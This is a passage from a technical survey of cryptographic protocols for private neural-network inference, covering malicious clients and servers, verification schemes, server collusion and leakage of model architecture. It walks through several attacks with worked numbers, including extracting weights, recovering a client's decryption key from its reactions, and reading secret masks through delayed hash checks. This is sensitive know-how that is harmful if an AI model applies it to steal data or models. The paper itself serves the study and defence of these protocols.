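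CRISP leaves several questions open. The server can't distribute the function keys alone because it would know the masks and could unmask the client's intermediate values. Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a third party or a separate protocol secure against malicious parties. The proof also treats CKKS results as exact, but they contain small errors, and the final check requires exactly zero. Fang and colleagues drop an earlier check against selective failure, partly because wrong inputs will cause an abort later, but in a selective-failure attack the client gets information from the abort itself.

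The protocol also seems to have a gap at the last layer. For each linear layer after the first, the client encrypts its share of the value, its share of the tag, and a complex number combining the two. One check uses the ciphertexts of the two shares, but the server multiplies the combined ciphertext by the weights. If a client changes only the combined ciphertext in a middle layer, the tag is wrong at the next ReLU. No ReLU follows the last layer, and the formula for the final check has no term for such a change. As written, the protocol appears to let a client submit the same input twice, add 1 to one of the last layer's inputs the second time, and subtract the first scores from the second to get a column of that layer's weights. A proof that the three ciphertexts agree would prevent this.

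All four client-malicious protocols have so far been shown only on image classifiers, but the attack is not limited to those models. Chen and Fan point out that it can be adapted to smooth functions such as swish, which is nearly linear over part of its range, because the client can shift values into that part.

### Designs that give the client nothing to alter

The attack works only if the client handles intermediate values. When the server evaluates the whole network on ciphertexts, as in CryptoNets, the client has no shares to shift. Xue and colleagues list this resistance to layer-by-layer extraction as an advantage of homomorphic inference. The client can still send malformed keys or ciphertexts, which require separate defences.

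A garbled circuit for the entire network also resists the attack. To change an intermediate value, the client would need the other key for that wire, which it can't compute.

Chen and Fan recommend both designs as alternatives to client-malicious protocols. Homomorphic evaluation protects against this attack only if it runs from start to finish without the client's help. If the server sends values back midway for the client to remove the noise or apply a ReLU, the client can shift them before returning them.

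## Servers that break the protocol or use the wrong model

Client-malicious protocols still rely on the server to behave honestly. A dishonest laboratory could deviate from the protocol to learn the patient's data or return a wrong score. It could also follow the protocol but run a cheaper model than the one the hospital is paying for.

The laboratory can steal data through the garbled circuit it builds for ReLU. It can corrupt the table entries that the hospital needs when the lowest bit of the hospital's share is 1. In the first example, the hospital's share was 73, so its evaluation would fail. If the hospital reports the failure, the laboratory learns that the hospital's share is odd. The laboratory's own share, 38, is even, so the hidden value must be odd too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conan* that a server can even steal inputs while returning results that look correct.

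### Why malicious security allows any model

When the server cheats, the trusted party in the malicious definition receives the weights W′ that the server has in effect supplied and sends f_W′(x) to the client. The server receives nothing, so it can't learn x. The client gets either the correct output for W′ or an abort, so the server can't falsify the computation.

But the trusted party accepts any W′ of the right shape. The laboratory can supply a hastily trained model, weights that give every patient the same score, or different weights for each patient, and the trusted party will compute the score with whatever it receives. As *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out, even a maliciously secure protocol therefore can't force the server to use a good model.

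### Mixing in samples with known answers

Dong and colleagues have the client test the server with public samples whose correct answers the client knows, such as labelled medical images. The client makes B copies of each of its R queries, adds T public samples and shuffles them all. It then runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol on every input. It accepts the results only if they agree across all copies of each query and the accuracy on the public samples reaches a threshold.

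Suppose the server wants to falsify the results of i queries. It must give the same wrong answer for all B copies of each one and answer everything else correctly. It can't see the inputs, so it has to pick iB positions blindly. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The server has C(RB + T, iB) possible choices, and only C(R, i) of them consist of complete sets of copies. Its chance of escaping is therefore

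C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB)

With two patients, two copies of each patient's input and two public samples, there are six inputs and 15 possible pairs. Only two of those pairs are copies of the same patient's input, so a server that falsifies one patient's result escapes detection with probability 2/15. To falsify both patients' results, the server must pick the four positions that hold their copies, and only one of the 15 possible choices is correct.

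Dong and colleagues prove that if the number of public samples, T, is at least the number of copies of each query, B, a dishonest server's best option is to cheat on a single query. Its chance of escaping detection is then at most R / C(RB + T, B), where R is the number of queries. For 512 queries with five copies of each and five public samples, this bound is about one in 1.8 trillion, below their target of 2⁻⁴⁰.

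This calculation doesn't cover a server that runs the same poor model on every input. Its answers are consistent, so only the accuracy check can expose it. Five samples are too few, because a model that is right 80% of the time gets all five right in about one run out of three. Dong and colleagues therefore set a separate minimum for T. Even with 100 samples and a 95% threshold, a model with 90% accuracy passes about 6% of the time. The server may also pass by training a lightweight model to memorise the public samples.

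Fusion gives weaker protection against data theft than its security theorem suggests. The proof reuses the simulator of the semi-honest protocol, which covers only servers that follow the protocol. If the laboratory corrupts a table and the hospital aborts, the laboratory still learns one bit of information.

Five copies make each query take about five times as much work, but semi-honest protocols are efficient enough that Fusion is still 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier maliciously secure protocol. With Fusion, a ResNet50 query takes 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication over a wide-area network.

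### Committing to a model before the first query

In Conan, the server commits to its weights, proves that they are accurate enough, and then has to use them for every query.

The commitment uses tags like those in MUSE, except that the client holds the key. Suppose the modulus is 101, the hospital's key is 7, and the hospital holds the random number 30 for the weight 2. A subprotocol gives the laboratory the tag 30 + 7·2 = 44 without revealing 30 or 7. To claim later that the weight was 3, the laboratory would need the tag 51, which it can't compute without the key.

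The laboratory then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy on a labelled test set the hospital chose. It needs to do this only once. The laboratory can't tune the model to the test set after committing, but it may have already trained on the set if the set is public.

During inference, the hospital and the laboratory hold shares x_C and x_S of each layer's input, so the layer's output is Wx_C + Wx_S. The laboratory computes Wx_S alone and proves that it used the committed weights. The parties compute Wx_C with additively homomorphic encryption, and checking the tags exposes any change. Checking Wx_S for an m-by-n matrix would normally take mn multiplication checks. Chen and colleagues reduce this to n by checking only a random combination of the matrix's rows, which the hospital chooses.

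For ReLU, the hospital builds the garbled circuit and the laboratory evaluates it. The laboratory doesn't create the garbled tables, so it can't corrupt them, and it can't compute the output keys for a wrong result. Conan needs up to 163 times less communication and 67 times less computation than general-purpose maliciously secure protocols.

Conan protects the hospital against all three kinds of cheating, but it assumes the hospital is semi-honest. A malicious hospital could spoil the tables to learn about the laboratory's shares. The commitment also convinces only the hospital that holds the key, so two hospitals can't use it to check that the laboratory gave them the same model. They could check this with a published fingerprint of the weights, as Tramèr and Boneh suggested.

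### Checking the server's work when the weights are public

When the weights are public, the client can check the server's arithmetic directly. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that does this for language models, where most of the computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices.

They build on Freivalds' algorithm, a classic test for matrix products. Suppose the server claims that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, −4) turns (3, 5) into (11, −17). The client picks random multipliers, say 3 and 2, and combines the rows: 3·(2, 1) + 2·(1, −4) = (8, −5). Multiplying this row by the input gives 8·3 − 5·5 = −1. Applying the same multipliers to the claimed output gives 3·11 − 2·17 = −1 as well, so the claim passes. If the server had returned (12, −17), the second result would have been 2, and the claim would have failed.

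Combining all the rows takes as much work as doing the multiplication. Combining only a few rows takes much less work, but a check of 31 rows out of 4,096 would miss a single wrong entry more than 99% of the time.

Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which stretches the output to eight times its length in their benchmark. An error in even one entry then affects at least half of the stretched entries. The client checks a random combination of 31 of them, which misses an error about once in a billion, and repeats the check with new random choices. The stretched matrix can be prepared in advance, and anyone can recompute it because it contains no secrets. The server does no extra work for the basic check.

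In Maverick's verification-only mode, the server reads the prompt, runs the whole model and sends the client the result of every matrix multiplication. The client recomputes the steps in between and checks the multiplications. In its privacy mode, the client computes those steps itself and sends the server only masked vectors to multiply.

| Goal | Verification-only mode | Privacy mode |
|---|---|---|
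| Prompt and reply hidden from server | no | yes |
| Wrong results detectable | yes | yes |
| Substituted model detectable | yes | yes |
| Weights hidden from client | no | no |

In verification-only mode, a laptop without a graphics card generated about 8 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics card generated about 18. These speeds were 81 to 270 times faster than running the model locally. With Llama 4, whose 400 billion parameters fit on neither machine, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. For the same model, Anthropic's zero-knowledge system FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof.

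The checks require a fast connection, since the laptop receives 13.8 MB per Qwen token. The client must also reproduce the server's intermediate steps bit for bit on different hardware, so Merbaum and colleagues built these steps only from basic operations that every standard processor rounds identically. Maverick's whole-number arithmetic changes perplexity by at most 0.2%.

The laptop needs only 3.3 GB of storage for Llama 4 because it prepares its random checks in advance and reuses them. Reuse is safe only while the checks stay completely secret from the server. A rejected answer leaks some information about them, so the client has to draw new checks after it catches the server cheating. For Qwen3-32B, drawing new checks requires keeping 256 GB of prepared data on disk.

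In privacy mode, the client must be able to remove each mask with little computation. It builds each mask by combining about 150 randomly chosen columns of a large public matrix, then removes it using precomputed products of those columns with the weights. The masks that Saini and colleagues broke combined only a few stored vectors. Maverick's security depends on the dual-LPN assumption, which implies that nobody can efficiently tell Maverick's masks from random vectors.

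Each multiplication takes a round trip, and Qwen3-32B needs 257 of them per token. At the laptop test's 10-millisecond delay, these round trips would take about 2.6 seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore tested privacy mode inside a data centre, with a trusted GPU as the client. In this test, Qwen2.5-72B generated 18 to 22 tokens per second, not counting the time to prepare the masks. MOSAIC, a similar system that also hides the weights from the server but doesn't verify results, generated 1.8 tokens per second.

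In both modes, the client can check each token as it arrives or check the whole reply at the end. The server learns nothing about the prompt from a rejection, because the check compares masked inputs with masked outputs and the server already knows both. But waiting until the end can leak information, because the client acts on unchecked results. The server could raise the score of the token that ends a reply and see whether the client stops, which reveals something about the other scores. The final check would detect the cheating only after the leak.

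### How a client's reaction can reveal its key

Homomorphic encryption by itself lets a server alter ciphertexts it can't read. In the toy scheme, (412, 5546) encrypts 3. The laboratory can add 100 to the second number to get (412, 5646), which decrypts to 4. The hospital can't detect the change.

The laboratory can also use made-up replies to find the key. Suppose valid scores run from 1 to 20, and the hospital's software repeats its request whenever a reply decrypts to anything else.

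1. The laboratory ignores the patient's data and replies with (1, 86).
2. The hospital subtracts 37 times 1, gets 49 and rounds it to 0. This isn't a valid score, so it asks again.
3. The laboratory replies with (1, 87). The hospital gets 50 and rounds it up to 100, a valid score of 1, so it doesn't ask again.
4. The laboratory concludes that the key is 87 − 50 = 37.

The laboratory can find any key below 10,000 with about 15 replies by narrowing the range systematically. It never sees a decrypted score, only whether the hospital repeats its request. Once it has the key, it can decrypt every patient file the hospital has sent. The keys of real schemes have thousands of coefficients, but an attacker can work through them in a similar way.

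Viand and colleagues (2023) warn in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a malicious server can recover keys through interactive attacks, and that virtually all applications assume an honest-but-curious server. IND-CPA doesn't rule out these attacks, because its definition gives the attacker no information about decryptions.

### Proving that the server computed on the right ciphertexts

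CCA1 and CCA2 are the two standard definitions of security against attackers who can request decryptions. In both, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, called the challenge, and must not be able to tell which message was encrypted. CCA1 allows decryption requests only before the attacker receives the challenge, while CCA2 also allows them afterwards for any ciphertext except the challenge.

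No homomorphic scheme can satisfy CCA2, since the attacker can add 1 to the challenge ciphertext, request the decryption of the result and subtract 1. Canard, Fontaine and colleagues report in *Relations among new CCA security notions for approximate FHE* that the homomorphic schemes in practical use, including CKKS, don't even satisfy CCA1.

In verifiable evaluation, the server attaches a short proof that it obtained its reply by applying a function f to certain input ciphertexts. Walter's *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* explains that this isn't enough for CCA1 security either, because the server can apply f correctly to ciphertexts it has tampered with. In the toy example, the laboratory could return (1, 87) unchanged and truthfully prove that it did so.

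The client can block this by storing the ciphertexts it sent and accepting only proofs about those. Walter calls this guarantee semi-active security and proves it for exact schemes, assuming the client does all the encryption itself. The client must also know f, which in private inference includes the weights. For a public model, the proof therefore also rules out substituting a different model. A laboratory with secret weights would have to commit to them and use a proof that hides them, which Walter's construction doesn't provide.

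*Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (Manulis and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a security notion called vCCA, for "verified chosen-ciphertext attack", which is stronger than CCA1 and weaker than CCA2. It requires an algorithm that traces every computed ciphertext back to its inputs and the function applied to them. After receiving the challenge ciphertext, the attacker may still request decryptions of any ciphertext not derived from it.

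To achieve vCCA, the client can sign its fresh ciphertexts, and the server then proves that it computed only on signed ones. With public-key encryption, each ciphertext can instead come with a second one that contains the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it. The key holder decrypts the second ciphertext, repeats the encryption and checks that the result matches the first. Walter notes, however, that decryption under vCCA only confirms that the server used some permitted function. If the permitted functions include the same network with different weights, vCCA doesn't prevent model substitution.

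Approximate schemes such as CKKS need a further condition, because a decrypted result contains an error that may depend on the message. Canard and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial scheme that adds one to small numbers before encrypting them. Suppose the challenge encrypts 0 or 1, so it contains 1 or 2. The attacker multiplies it by an encryption of 0, which contains 1. The product should be 0 in either case, but it decrypts to 1 or 2 and reveals the message.

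Under vCCA, the attacker can't request this decryption, because the ciphertext derives from the challenge. Canard and colleagues define vCCA-D, which allows the request whenever both messages should give the same result, and still requires that the attacker learn nothing. The two notions are equivalent for exact schemes, but vCCA-D is strictly stronger for approximate ones. The signing and second-ciphertext constructions achieve vCCA-D if the underlying scheme withstands passive attacks that use decryptions.

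These guarantees require a lot of computation, because the server has to prove that it carried out a homomorphic computation correctly, and that computation is already slow. The constructions also need proofs with special extraction properties, which Walter says most practical proof systems lack. Canard and colleagues leave practical versions to future work and suggest starting with simple functions such as averages, which are much simpler than a language model.

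Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026) achieve security stronger than CCA1 without general-purpose proof systems, relying only on the assumption that fully homomorphic encryption already needs for IND-CPA. Their scheme is "one-hop", meaning the server can compute on fresh ciphertexts but not on the results of earlier computations. This is enough for classifying one image, but not for a language model with an encrypted KV cache, which computes on earlier results at every token.

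## Inference outsourced to two or more servers

So far, the hospital and the laboratory have mostly done the cryptography themselves, but they can also outsource it to servers. The hospital splits every number in the patient's file into two shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different companies. The laboratory can do the same with its weights. The servers compute on the shares and return shares of the score, which the hospital adds to recover the score.

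Outsourcing inference spares the hospital most of the work and is usually faster. Maeng and Suh (2024), in *Accelerating ReLU for MPC-Based Private Inference with a Communication-Efficient Sign Estimation*, cite a 15-fold speed advantage over client-server protocols, which need slow homomorphic encryption. But the patient's data is safe only as long as the two companies running the servers don't pool what they see, an assumption called non-collusion.

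### Which parties may be corrupt together

A two-party definition specifies whether each party may be semi-honest or malicious. With more parties, it must also list the sets of parties that one adversary may control at the same time. In the semi-honest case, for each set T on the list, a simulator must produce the combined view of everyone in T from their inputs and outputs alone. The definition does not cover an adversary that controls a set not on the list.

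*Impala* (Choi, Reagen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the weights on a cloud server and adds a proxy that takes over most of the client's part in a protocol like Gazelle. This cuts the client's traffic by a factor of more than 3,500, although the proxy alone would slow inference. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) spreads both the input and the weights over three servers. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds a helper to any number of parties. A laboratory can also encrypt its model and rent a single cloud to run it.

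| Setting | Corruption the definition tolerates | Smallest coalitions it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | either server, semi-honest | both servers |
| Cloud and proxy | any one of client, cloud and proxy, semi-honest | any two of them |
| Two servers and a dealer of random numbers | either server, semi-honest | both servers, or the dealer and one server |
| Three or four servers with an honest majority | any one server, malicious | any two servers |
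| n parties and a helper | up to n − 1 parties, malicious, or the helper, semi-honest | the helper and any one party |
| One cloud running an encrypted model | cloud and client, or cloud and model owner, all semi-honest | a malicious cloud and the client |

Some definitions leave out the client. Cheng and colleagues count only the three servers as parties, so their definition doesn't cover what a client that controls one of the servers could learn about the model's weights.

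### How two servers can collude

Suppose the hospital splits 3 into 71 and 32, and 5 into 18 and 87, modulo 100. Server A gets (71, 18) and server B gets (32, 87). Each pair alone is random. If B sends its pair to A, A can add the two pairs modulo 100 to recover the patient's file, (3, 5). A can recover the laboratory's weights and every intermediate value in the same way.

The hospital can't detect collusion between the servers, because they send the same protocol messages and return the same score whether or not they collude. They can even collude years later if both have kept their records.

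No protocol can prevent two colluding servers from recovering the input, because their shares together have to determine it. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which deals with decision trees, therefore calls non-collusion inherent to privacy with two servers. Integrity doesn't require non-collusion if the servers jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof of the result, because then they can't falsify the result even if they all collude.

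### Helpers that supply randomness

To multiply two shared numbers, the servers can use random numbers that a dealer prepared in advance. For example, the dealer picks a = 12 and b = 9 and gives the servers shares of a, b and ab. To multiply the secrets 7 and 3, the servers reveal 7 − 12 = −5 and 3 − 9 = −6 to each other. They can then compute shares of (−5)(−6) + (−5)b + (−6)a + ab, which equals 30 − 45 − 72 + 108 = 21.

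The dealer never sees the −5. If either server passes it on, the dealer adds 12 and has the secret 7.

Wang and colleagues give the helper a larger role. For every value x in the network, the helper knows a mask λ and the other parties know x + λ. An adversary may either control all but one of those parties and make them do anything, or read the helper's records, but not both. With ten parties, the protocol withstands nine malicious ones, but the helper can recover x if even one party sends it x + λ.

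In return, the helper prepares material that other protocols produce through long exchanges. On a local network, image classifiers ran 2.3 to 6.8 times faster than in earlier systems that tolerate the same number of malicious parties. The protocol also provides fairness, meaning that either all parties receive the result or none do. The helper releases the masks on the output only after the checks pass, so a cheating party can't take the result and disconnect before the others receive it. Fairness adds little when only the hospital receives a result. The parties use the helper's random numbers without checking them, so a malicious helper could spoil the computation.

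### What an honest majority buys

In an honest majority, fewer than half of the servers are corrupt. With three or four servers, that means at most one.

Three-server designs usually give each server two of three shares, as in the CrypTen example. If the secret is again 7, the servers hold (62, 30), (30, 15) and (15, 62). If the laboratory splits the weight 3 into 20, 40 and 43, it distributes those shares in the same pattern. Multiplying 7 by 3 share by share gives nine products, and at least one server holds both factors of each. The first server computes 62·20 + 62·40 + 30·20 = 4,320, or 20 modulo 100. The second and third servers get 90 and 11, and the three results add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100. The servers need no homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer. Each sends one masked number to another server, so that every server again holds two of the three shares.

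The overlap also helps to expose lies, because two servers know each share and at least one of them is honest.

The drawback is that any two servers together hold all three shares, so a hospital that moves from two servers to three has three pairs to worry about instead of one. If each server independently had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least two being breached would be about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for both servers in a two-server setup.

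In Mosformer, one of the three servers may be malicious, and the honest ones may have to abort. Cheng and colleagues compare numbers using function secret sharing, as FuseFSS does, but without an outside dealer, because each server prepares keys for the other two. A valid pair of keys expands into shares of a list such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, with a single 1 at a secret position.

A malicious server could prepare bad keys, so the recipients test them. They check that at most one entry is nonzero, then that the entries add up to 1 and that the position of the 1 matches the position the third server gave them in shares. The tests don't reveal this position. During inference, all three pairs of servers run the comparison, and a tag check like the one in MUSE catches errors that the malicious server adds.

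On a basic transformer, Mosformer was up to 5.3 times faster than earlier three-server systems with malicious security. On BERT and GPT-2, its online phase, which excludes key preparation, was also faster than several semi-honest systems. Cheng and colleagues describe malicious security for transformers with only two parties as an open problem.

### Consistency checks that came too late

In Trident, a 2020 protocol with three main servers and a helper, one server sends each message and another sends a hash, a short fingerprint, of what the message should be. To save communication, the servers delay the hashes until they have computed the whole network, then exchange hashes covering all the messages just before revealing the result. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) showed in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* that this delay lets a malicious server read secrets.

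Suppose three servers store the secret 7 as 14, which is 7 plus the masks 62, 30 and 15, modulo 100. Each server holds the 14 and all but one of the masks. Server 1, for example, is missing the 62.

1. In an earlier multiplication, server 1 sends server 3 a number that is too large by 1. Server 3 continues with a wrong value.
2. The next step multiplies that value by the secret 7. Server 2 sends server 1 the correct message, say 80. Server 3's version is off by the missing mask, so it has 80 − 62 = 18.
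3. At the end, server 3 sends server 1 the hash of 18. Server 1 hashes 80, 79, 78 and so on until it finds the match, which tells it that the mask is 62.
4. Server 1 subtracts all three masks from 14 and gets −93, which stands for 7.

The honest servers always detect the cheating, but by then server 1 has the secret. With 32-bit numbers, the search takes at most about four billion hashes, which is feasible. With much larger numbers, server 1 can still test a guess.

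Brüggemann and Schneider found the same flaw in Fantastic Four, a four-server protocol, and in Quad, published in 2025. A fourth protocol, SWIFT, seems to resist the attack on its multiplications, but its description is ambiguous about how parties submit inputs, and the protocol is insecure under one reading. The original security proofs covered versions that check each message immediately, while the designers described the delayed check only in the text, as an optimisation. Three software packages, including MP-SPDZ, contained vulnerable code, and their maintainers addressed the problem before the attack became public.

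Checking after every layer would stop the attack, but it adds communication in deep networks. Hiding the hashes and revealing only which checks passed would still let server 1 learn whether the missing mask is zero. Brüggemann and Schneider instead feed all the hashes into one small secure computation that outputs a single bit, indicating whether every pair matched. Cheating makes at least one pair differ, so the output is "no" whatever the secrets are. For Trident, this takes three secure multiplications, regardless of the network's size.

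Fantastic Four also has a robust variant, meant to deliver the result even if one server cheats. When a recipient complains that a message and its hash disagree, the cheat must be the sender, the server that supplied the hash, or the recipient. The fourth server must therefore be honest, so the others give it their shares and it finishes the computation alone. This is consistent with the definition because the adversary controls only one server. But the fourth server can now read the patient's file and the weights, so the hospital must trust it not to exploit them.

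A "private" version avoids this by excluding the suspected servers. The delayed checks break both versions, because a server with corrupted data can be mistaken for the cheater. The one-bit check doesn't fix this, since it doesn't identify who cheated first.

### A cloud that runs an encrypted model

A laboratory without enough computing power can run its model on a rented cloud server without revealing the weights. In multi-key homomorphic encryption, a hospital encrypts its input under its own key and the laboratory encrypts the weights under another. The cloud combines them into an encrypted score that can be decrypted only with both keys. The laboratory partially decrypts the score, and the hospital completes the decryption. Because the cloud has neither key, the weights stay hidden even if it shares all its records with the hospital, as long as it follows the protocol.

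A malicious cloud can return the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted score. The laboratory can't detect the switch because the score is private, so it has to do its part of the decryption without seeing the result. The hospital then completes the decryption and reads the weights. *SONNI* calls this the Silver Platter attack.

Its proposed defence relies on each ciphertext having slots for many numbers, for example 1,024. The laboratory fills a few slots with test inputs whose results it knows, and shuffles them among the hospital's slots. It also multiplies every result by a secret random number. The hospital must send a hash of the test results, and the laboratory reveals the random numbers only if the hash is correct.

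With d ordinary slots and m test slots, the cloud can steal k weights undetected with probability at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. For a small model with 32,768 weights and two test slots, this gives 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸.

That number is the chance of stealing every weight without raising an alarm, and a cloud that steals fewer weights is much more likely to go undetected. By the same formula, a cloud that steals one weight per query can take 10 weights undetected with probability 98% and 100 weights with probability 82%. On average, it gets about 500 before the first alarm. When an alarm is raised, the laboratory can't tell whether the cloud or the hospital cheated, a problem that *SONNI* leaves open. Using 512 test slots cuts the chance of stealing 10 weights undetected to less than 0.1%, but the tests then take up half the capacity.

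The bound also depends on detecting every change to a test slot. CKKS results contain small errors, so the laboratory and the hospital compare rounded values. The cloud could apparently add a tiny multiple of a weight to every slot without changing most of the rounded results. The hospital could then estimate the weights by subtracting the results of an honest run from the altered ones.

### Splitting the weights between a trusted and an untrusted machine

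*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) considers a model owner that wants to run most of its model on a machine it doesn't trust, such as an edge device. The owner splits each weight matrix W into W_C + W_D, keeps W_C on a trusted machine and gives W_D to the untrusted one.

A model is an ε-approximation of another if its expected error is at most 1 + ε times the other's. A split is safe if W_D doesn't help an attacker who can already query the model. More precisely, whenever an efficient attacker with W_D and query access can build an ε₁-approximation, some efficient attacker with query access alone can build an ε₂-approximation, with ε₂ close to ε₁.

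Under this definition, a split is safe if it reveals no more than queries to the model do. So if anyone can extract a linear model with five queries, every split of that model counts as safe, even one that reveals all the weights.

During inference, the trusted machine masks the input to every layer after the first, and the untrusted machine multiplies by W_D, much as in the systems that Saini and colleagues studied. The trusted machine then removes the mask, adds its own part of the result and applies the non-linear function. Jain and colleagues prove that the untrusted machine sees only uniformly random numbers, apart from the input and the final output. If it returns wrong results, a random check like the one in Maverick fails to detect them with probability at most L/pᵏ, for L layers, k checks per layer and a prime modulus p.

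The proof covers the messages but assumes that the split is safe. Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the split with a heuristic from a companion paper. The trusted machine keeps the components with the largest singular values, which correspond to the directions in which the matrix stretches its input most. If a matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the trusted machine keeps the 10 and the untrusted machine gets the 1.

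The safety of such splits is doubtful because the trusted part must be small to save the owner any work. An attacker with W_D is therefore like a client who has a near copy of the model, which an attacker with only queries lacks.

The protocol also gives the client's input to both machines, so it protects only the weights. The owner has to multiply every new mask by W_D in advance, because Saini and colleagues broke the shortcut of recombining old masks.

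### Whether the servers will stay apart

*P²RAG* (2026), a two-server system for private document search, repeats an argument that Microsoft researchers made in 2011. The argument is that collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the companies' commercial interests, and that attackers who break into the two systems separately may be unable to coordinate. The paper's deployed examples are Signal's key-recovery service, which combines secure hardware from different platforms, and Coinbase's wallet service, which is split between Coinbase's server and the user's device. The Coinbase example supports the argument better because the user controls one of the two parties, whereas Signal's design guards against a single bad hardware maker rather than collusion between two operators.

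*Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, assumes two competing cloud providers and argues that they have no incentive to collude, since doing so would leave evidence with a competitor. But a competitor that revealed the evidence would also expose its own part in the collusion, and rival companies have formed cartels before.

Maeng and Suh rely on "policies and contracts" to keep the servers from colluding. A contract lets the hospital sue if it discovers collusion. Auditors can check that the servers have different owners and administrators. They can also check that the servers delete their shares after each query, which limits later collusion, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy.

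Placing the two servers close together speeds up inference but makes them harder to keep separate. Maeng and Suh tested two servers on a fast local network to represent allied companies with machines in the same data centre, where one intruder or dishonest employee might reach both. The same risk arises when the two companies rent from one cloud provider or belong to one parent company. Maeng and Suh also left the model unencrypted on both servers. This suits a public model, but only a confidentiality agreement would protect the weights of a private one.

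A court can also order two companies in the same country to hand over their shares, and perhaps to keep the order secret. Placing the servers in different countries makes this harder, though governments cooperate in investigations. *Silent Guardians* suggests protocols in which the servers never need to communicate with each other, along with incentives that make collusion unprofitable. These incentives may deter companies from colluding, but they don't protect the shares from court orders or hackers.

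*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) involves only the user and the service provider. With SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, it takes 2.8 seconds and 420 MiB of communication per image, so a hospital with a model of that size doesn't need to trust a second company.

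## What the protocol reveals about the model's architecture

In most two-party protocols, the laboratory's weights stay on its server, but the hospital knows the network's architecture. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference describes a model's architecture as essentially the order and layout of its mathematical operations. For the laboratory's network, that means the number of layers, the type and width of each, and the connections between them.

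*Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, lists four secrecy goals. Almost all protocols are designed to hide the input, the result and the weights, but only some are designed to hide the architecture as well.

### Facts that protocols declare public

Most threat models include a clause that makes the architecture public. In *EncFormer* (2026), a protocol for transformers, "the model architecture is known to both parties". Diaa and colleagues specify "the dimensions and type of each layer" and the size of the modulus. They also replace ReLU with a polynomial whose coefficients are public because each party multiplies its own shares by them.

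*SecMoE* covers language models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Its public information also includes the number of experts and the homomorphic encryption parameters.

Some public facts depend on the trained weights or the training data, such as the fact that ResNet50 needs 37-bit numbers in CrypTFlow2. Diaa and colleagues train the network to keep the input of every activation function within a small range, so their coefficients probably reveal less.

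### Message counts

In an interactive protocol, the client needs to know most of the architecture to do its part. In the one-layer example, the laboratory sends the hospital a garbled circuit with one ReLU per neuron, so the hospital learns that the layer has two neurons. If the laboratory then asks for another encrypted share, the hospital knows there is another layer. *Cheetah* (Reagen, Choi and colleagues, 2020), a faster version of Gazelle's linear layers, acknowledges that the client can learn the number and shape of the layers in this way.

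The number of rounds also depends on the activation function. Diaa and colleagues count nine rounds per ReLU in CrypTen with 64-bit numbers, two for a fourth-degree polynomial, and one with their own protocol. Someone watching the connection can't read the messages, but may be able to count the rounds and estimate the number of layers.

Interactive protocols can still hide some details of the linear layers. Image networks use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the filter) across the image in steps of a fixed size (the stride). In the version of CrypTFlow2 that uses homomorphic encryption, the server computes the convolutions. Rathee and colleagues report that this version hides the filter sizes, the strides, and whether a layer is a convolution or an ordinary matrix multiplication. It hides more than tools based on oblivious transfer but less than fully homomorphic ones.

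### Encryption parameters

When the server evaluates the whole network on ciphertexts, the client sees no messages between layers. But the client still needs the encryption parameters, which can reveal how deep the network is.

CKKS stores fractions as scaled whole numbers. If the scale is 2⁴⁰, the product of two stored numbers has the scale 2⁸⁰. The server divides by about 2⁴⁰ to restore the scale, which also removes a 40-bit factor from the ciphertext modulus. Without bootstrapping, the modulus therefore needs one such factor for every multiplication in a row. A common setup adds two 60-bit factors, one for the final result and one for the keys. A modulus of b bits then allows

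L = (b − 120) / 40

successive multiplications. If b is 320, the client knows that the network multiplies at most five times in a row.

*HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolset that runs existing models on encrypted data and chooses the parameters automatically. The paper acknowledges that, in the CKKS version, the client can derive the maximum number of multiplications and the maximum range of the intermediate values, but it states that neither the exact architecture nor any weights leak.

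The bound can be informative because HE-MAN keeps the parameters as small as possible for speed. A linear layer uses one multiplication, and the cubic polynomial that replaces ReLU uses two. A network that alternates between k linear layers and k − 1 ReLUs therefore has a depth of k + 2(k − 1) = 3k − 2. HE-MAN's network with the CryptoNets architecture has a depth of 7, so k must be 3, which is correct. LeNet-5 has a depth of 15, which the formula can't produce. Its five linear layers and four ReLUs account for 13, and the other two multiplications presumably come from layers that average neighbouring values. The widths of the layers stay hidden in both cases.

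The total length of the modulus is a poorer guide to the network's depth than the number of factors. HE-MAN uses 218 bits for the network of depth 7 and 228 bits for a face-recognition classifier of depth 2. With two more factors than the depth in each case, the factors average about 24 bits in the first modulus and 57 in the second. But software for CKKS normally lists the factors separately, so the client can count them.

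A provider can hide the depth by using the same parameters for every model. If it gave the small network the parameters that HE-MAN chose for LeNet-5, both the number of coefficients and the length of the modulus would double, making each fresh ciphertext four times as large. The server should also return every result with the same number of factors left in its modulus, or the client can see how many the computation used.

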